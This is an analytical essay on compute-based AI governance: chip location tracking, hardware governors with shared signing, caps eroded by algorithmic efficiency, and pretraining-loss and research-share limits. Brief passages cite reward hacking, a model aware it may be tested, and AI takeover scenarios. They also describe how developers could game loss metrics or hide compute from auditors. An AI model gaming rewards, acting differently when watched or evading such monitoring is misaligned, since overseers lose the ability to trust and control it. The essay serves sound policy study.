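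The mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The department could accept periodic inspections instead, but Rehman objects that an owner who knows the schedule can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Another option is the signal check that Aguirre describes. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) calls for a "trusted, landmark server" to verify where a chip is.

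In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

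NVIDIA's actions since then support Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving a chip's identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bill and two related ones to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law.

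Even so, the Chip Security Act would leave most of Aguirre's second stage undone. It applies to chips abroad, while many of the largest clusters are in the US. It also concerns where a chip is, not how much it computes or for whom. It would help a rate cap mainly by making chipmakers keep track of their chips after selling them, which a governor would also have to do.

### Old chips and Chinese chips

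Millions of AI chips are already in use without any such controls, and each year of delay adds more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity will stay outside hardware governance for a substantial period, even if every new chip complies. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install new firmware, or make installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. This would work best on large companies that want the next generation of chips, and those companies are also the most likely to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. An operator who tried to reach the cap with old H100s would need about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which is hard to hide.

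Chinese chips are harder to control. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories make, and American rules can't require those chips to have a built-in limit on computation. Under Aguirre's proposed treaty, China would impose the requirements on its own chipmakers. The plan can therefore help verify a limit that China has already decided to accept, but it can't force one on China. Aguirre acknowledges that both countries must first decide independently not to build superintelligence.

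American policy is moving away from such an agreement. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills Scott backed, would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. This would slow China's progress towards 10^20 FLOP/s, but it would also push Chinese developers towards chips that no American governor can control. Petrie suggests that licensing could instead let NVIDIA sell chips to buyers that export controls now exclude. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

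### Who can switch the chips off

Aguirre expects objections about privacy and replies that the governor would need only telemetry, such as how much each chip has computed, not access to data or models. He adds that anyone could inspect the monitoring software. This is a good answer for location checks and metered licences, but a weaker one for the rate cap as he defines it, because to tell whether 10,000 agents form one system, the governor has to know which of them exchange messages. Signed totals could reduce what the governor sees, but someone would still have to check that operators pass the totals on.

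Aguirre also concedes that the plan "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He replies that this is safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies, which would nationalise the most powerful AI itself. But a government could do both, and control over licences would make a merger easier. It could withhold permission from a political opponent's company as well as from an unsafe system.

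Petrie argues that chipmakers could distribute licences but probably shouldn't decide who gets them, because of their conflict of interest. A seller earns money from each chip and gains little by discovering that a customer has broken the rules. Recent events support Petrie's concern. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that in early December, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang admitted that some of the company's chips had ended up in China and said it hadn't known.

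Aguirre's best safeguard is to divide control of the chips among several governors. A chip could require signatures from N of M governors, so that stopping it would take M − N + 1 of them refusing to sign. If the US and China were the only two governors, either could shut down the other's data centres if both had to sign, but neither could if one signature were enough. With five governors and three signatures required, neither country alone could stop a system or keep one running, but both would have to trust the other three governors with their most valuable computers.

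## Whether a computation limit still limits capability

Even if every chip stays within the caps, they limit the number of operations, not what an AI system can do with them. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable systems with less computation, so fixed caps limit capability less. Hooker (2024) raised this problem for computation thresholds in general in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

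Aguirre accepts the objection that more efficient algorithms would weaken a fixed computation limit. He cites an older study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the most capable AI systems improved as fast, he writes, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives a much higher estimate of the gain in algorithmic efficiency, about sixfold a year.

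If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a fixed cap loses a factor of ten in ln 10 / ln g years. That is 2.5 years at Aguirre's figure and 1.3 years at the newer one. To stay as strict as it was in March 2025, the rate cap would have to fall like this:

| Date | At 2.5-fold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| December 2026 | 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
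| December 2027 | 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

At the sixfold rate, the equally strict cap today is about 4,400 H100s instead of 101,000. A year from now it will be below 10^18 FLOP/s, Aguirre's reporting threshold.

But the sixfold estimate is for training, and the rate cap applies to running a model. Developers who want the most from a training budget usually increase the model's size and its data in about the same proportion. Training computation depends on the product of the two, so a sixfold saving shrinks the model by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. Each token then takes about 2.4 times less computation, which would put the rate cap close to the middle column of the table. But developers can shrink a model further by distilling it, and newer models may write far more text before they answer, so the true figure for inference could be well above or below 2.4.

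### Frontier models at a tenth of the total cap

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave much more direct evidence on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is under a tenth of the total cap, and many took far less. Kaplan also said that a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure.

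If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 achieves what would have taken 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in March 2025. So if governments had adopted Aguirre's cap on total computation when he published it, developers could now legally train models that would have needed more than twice the cap at the time.

Aguirre's way of counting would probably give a higher figure than Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, but Aguirre's rule on distillation could add the training of a larger model. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and learned from one that took 3 × 10^26 would count as 3.8 × 10^26, which is nearly five times the figure for its own training but would still be legal.

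The count also includes earlier generations of models. If a company trains ten models with 10^26 FLOP each, and each learns partly from unedited outputs of the one before, the tenth model's total includes all ten training runs and reaches the cap. The total cap might therefore stop a developer like Anthropic after all, but because of how the company got its data. A rival that built an equally capable model from human writing could continue.

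The disclosure worried people who want international agreements on computation. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most such proposals. One of them, Plan A, would make developers publish better algorithms. Its designers assumed that inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less computation than Plan A's designers thought, smaller, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier and that a pause couldn't last as long.

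Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models may not include the largest, Mythos and Fable. He thinks the important quantity is the computation that the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's better methods reduce that by a factor of three, a rival still needs 10^26 FLOP to match it. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, the cap on total computation would still block the biggest new model but allow most others.

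Aguirre would require regular permission for any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. A hidden project using a cluster just below that speed, at 40 per cent of its peak, would today need nearly eight years to train a model that takes 10^26 operations. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, training an equally capable model will take only 10^25 operations by spring 2028, and the same cluster could finish in under ten months. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes this as a general weakness of restraint: algorithmic research is harder to monitor than chips, so any computation that escapes a limit becomes more powerful over time.

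### What the rate cap can still restrain

A developer who trains efficiently may never come near the total cap, but the rate cap still applies when the finished model runs. That could make the rate cap more useful now than when Aguirre proposed it, because attention has moved from the size of single models to AI systems that do AI research. At The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in October 2026, several speakers suggested limiting how intelligent future systems may become. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) lists possible ways to do this, including limits on a system's computation and on how many copies of itself it may run. The rate cap would restrict both. Newton adds that nobody yet has the means to enforce such limits.

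For agents that only read and write, however, the cap was loose from the start. It allows about 18 million copies of a 405-billion-parameter model to run at human speed. If a model a fifth of that size can now do the same work, the cap allows 90 million copies. A research project would run out of useful work for them long before it reached the limit.

Agents that do AI research have to train test models to find out which ideas work, and this can take far more computation than thinking of the ideas. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. Under Aguirre's definition, an experiment's computation counts towards the rate of the agents that read its result, since a different result could change what they write next. The rate cap therefore covers the agents and their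 experiments together, unless a person makes a significant change to the instructions along the way.

The limit could restrict a large AI company quite severely. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a one-gigawatt site of Rubin chips performs about 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its computation for capabilities research (work that makes AI more capable). At this site, that would be about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the company automated all of the research as a single project, it would have to cut the project's computation by three-quarters or bring people back into the work.

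Efficiency gains weaken this limit too, and an automated laboratory would be built to find them. A laboratory held at 10^20 FLOP/s could reduce the computation its agents and experiments need, then use what it frees up to look for more improvements. Whether the cap would stop a runaway depends on how much computation each new discovery takes. A fixed rate will hold researchers back more each year if progress requires larger and larger experiments, but it will hardly matter if small experiments are enough. Kaplan's remark about the importance of computation supports the first possibility, while the modest size of Anthropic's training runs supports the second.

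### Lowering the limits and gaining time

Aguirre doesn't expect the starting values to last. In his proposed treaty, the international agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, but each reduction would be harder to pass than the last. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a total cap of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would be as strict as the original, but it could outlaw models that companies already sell. About 1,100 Rubin chips could exceed the equivalent rate cap, so it would apply to many more owners. Aguirre notes that faster chips already make a fixed limit apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and lowering the limit would speed this up.

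Aguirre also argues that the caps would give people "valuable time" even if they eventually fail. He expects them to become harder to maintain over the next decade, and says governments may need rules based on risk or capability instead. At the rates of progress above, the first tenfold loss comes after about one to three years. That could be enough time to set up a licensing agency, but Aguirre points out that the European Union needed about three and a half years to bring its AI Act into effect.

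Aguirre's other measures, liability and licensing, depend mostly on what a system can do, so better algorithms don't weaken them in the same way. The exception is the safe harbour from strict liability, which a developer can claim by staying under a computation threshold of at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. If a government set the threshold at those maximums and counted training computation as narrowly as Anthropic does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would meet the training condition. Some of the world's most capable systems could then avoid the strict liability that Aguirre relies on to deter dangerous AGI.

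Governments could fix this by choosing a lower threshold. Laws in California and New York also use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models their safety rules cover, and Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10^25, 机器之心 reports.

### Limits that measure something else

*A Narrow Path*, another plan to prevent superintelligence, relies more on prohibitions. As Aguirre describes it, a single international body would carry out all frontier development, and certain kinds of AI would be illegal. He endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own. A ban on a kind of AI still applies when algorithms improve, but officials have to agree on which systems it covers. Aguirre hoped to avoid that difficulty by counting operations.

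In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes measuring the model itself by tracking its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a computation cap, a loss limit accounts for better algorithms, since a developer who reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation still reaches the limit. For this reason the commentator Tenobrus calls it "directionally much better than just compute", in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

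Such a limit could take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than before. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November, and at the recent pace the company would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

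Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and accounts for much of what recent models can do. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
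|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Aguirre's cap on total computation avoids this problem because it includes the computation used in reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also warns that developers could make their models' loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how they adjust the model at the end of pretraining. Customers wouldn't notice, because they pay for the finished product. A count of operations is harder to cheat in this way, because a developer who wants a lower count has to do less computation or hide some of it.

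A shared limit on loss per token would also be difficult to apply across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. The limit would need a correction for this, much as a computation cap needs conversion factors for different number formats.

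Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe, because developers would use more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Flaws in the training rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got larger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test. He would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including capability after all training and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

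Larsen and Dean would limit capabilities research directly. AI companies would log what their chips are doing, outside auditors would check the logs, and each company would keep that research below a set share of its computation. This would restrict the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which a limit on finished models does not. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, prefers this approach for that reason. He argues that if companies keep finding better algorithms during a pause, Chinese theft of those algorithms could end the pause abruptly.

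It is difficult to decide what counts as capabilities research, since work on safety can also make models more capable. A company could also mislabel its work or run it on someone else's chips. In a longer version of the proposal under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) say the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of all computation, a company that reports 15 per cent might be using 21.

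For a company with one gigawatt of Rubin chips, a 15 per cent share is about 10^20 FLOP/s, close to Aguirre's rate cap. Under the share limit, the company could double its research by doubling its chips, whereas a fixed rate cap would prevent this if the research were one automated project. But the share limit applies even when people direct every experiment. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay a runaway in AI research by about a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to establish a more durable agreement, such as Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Plan S.
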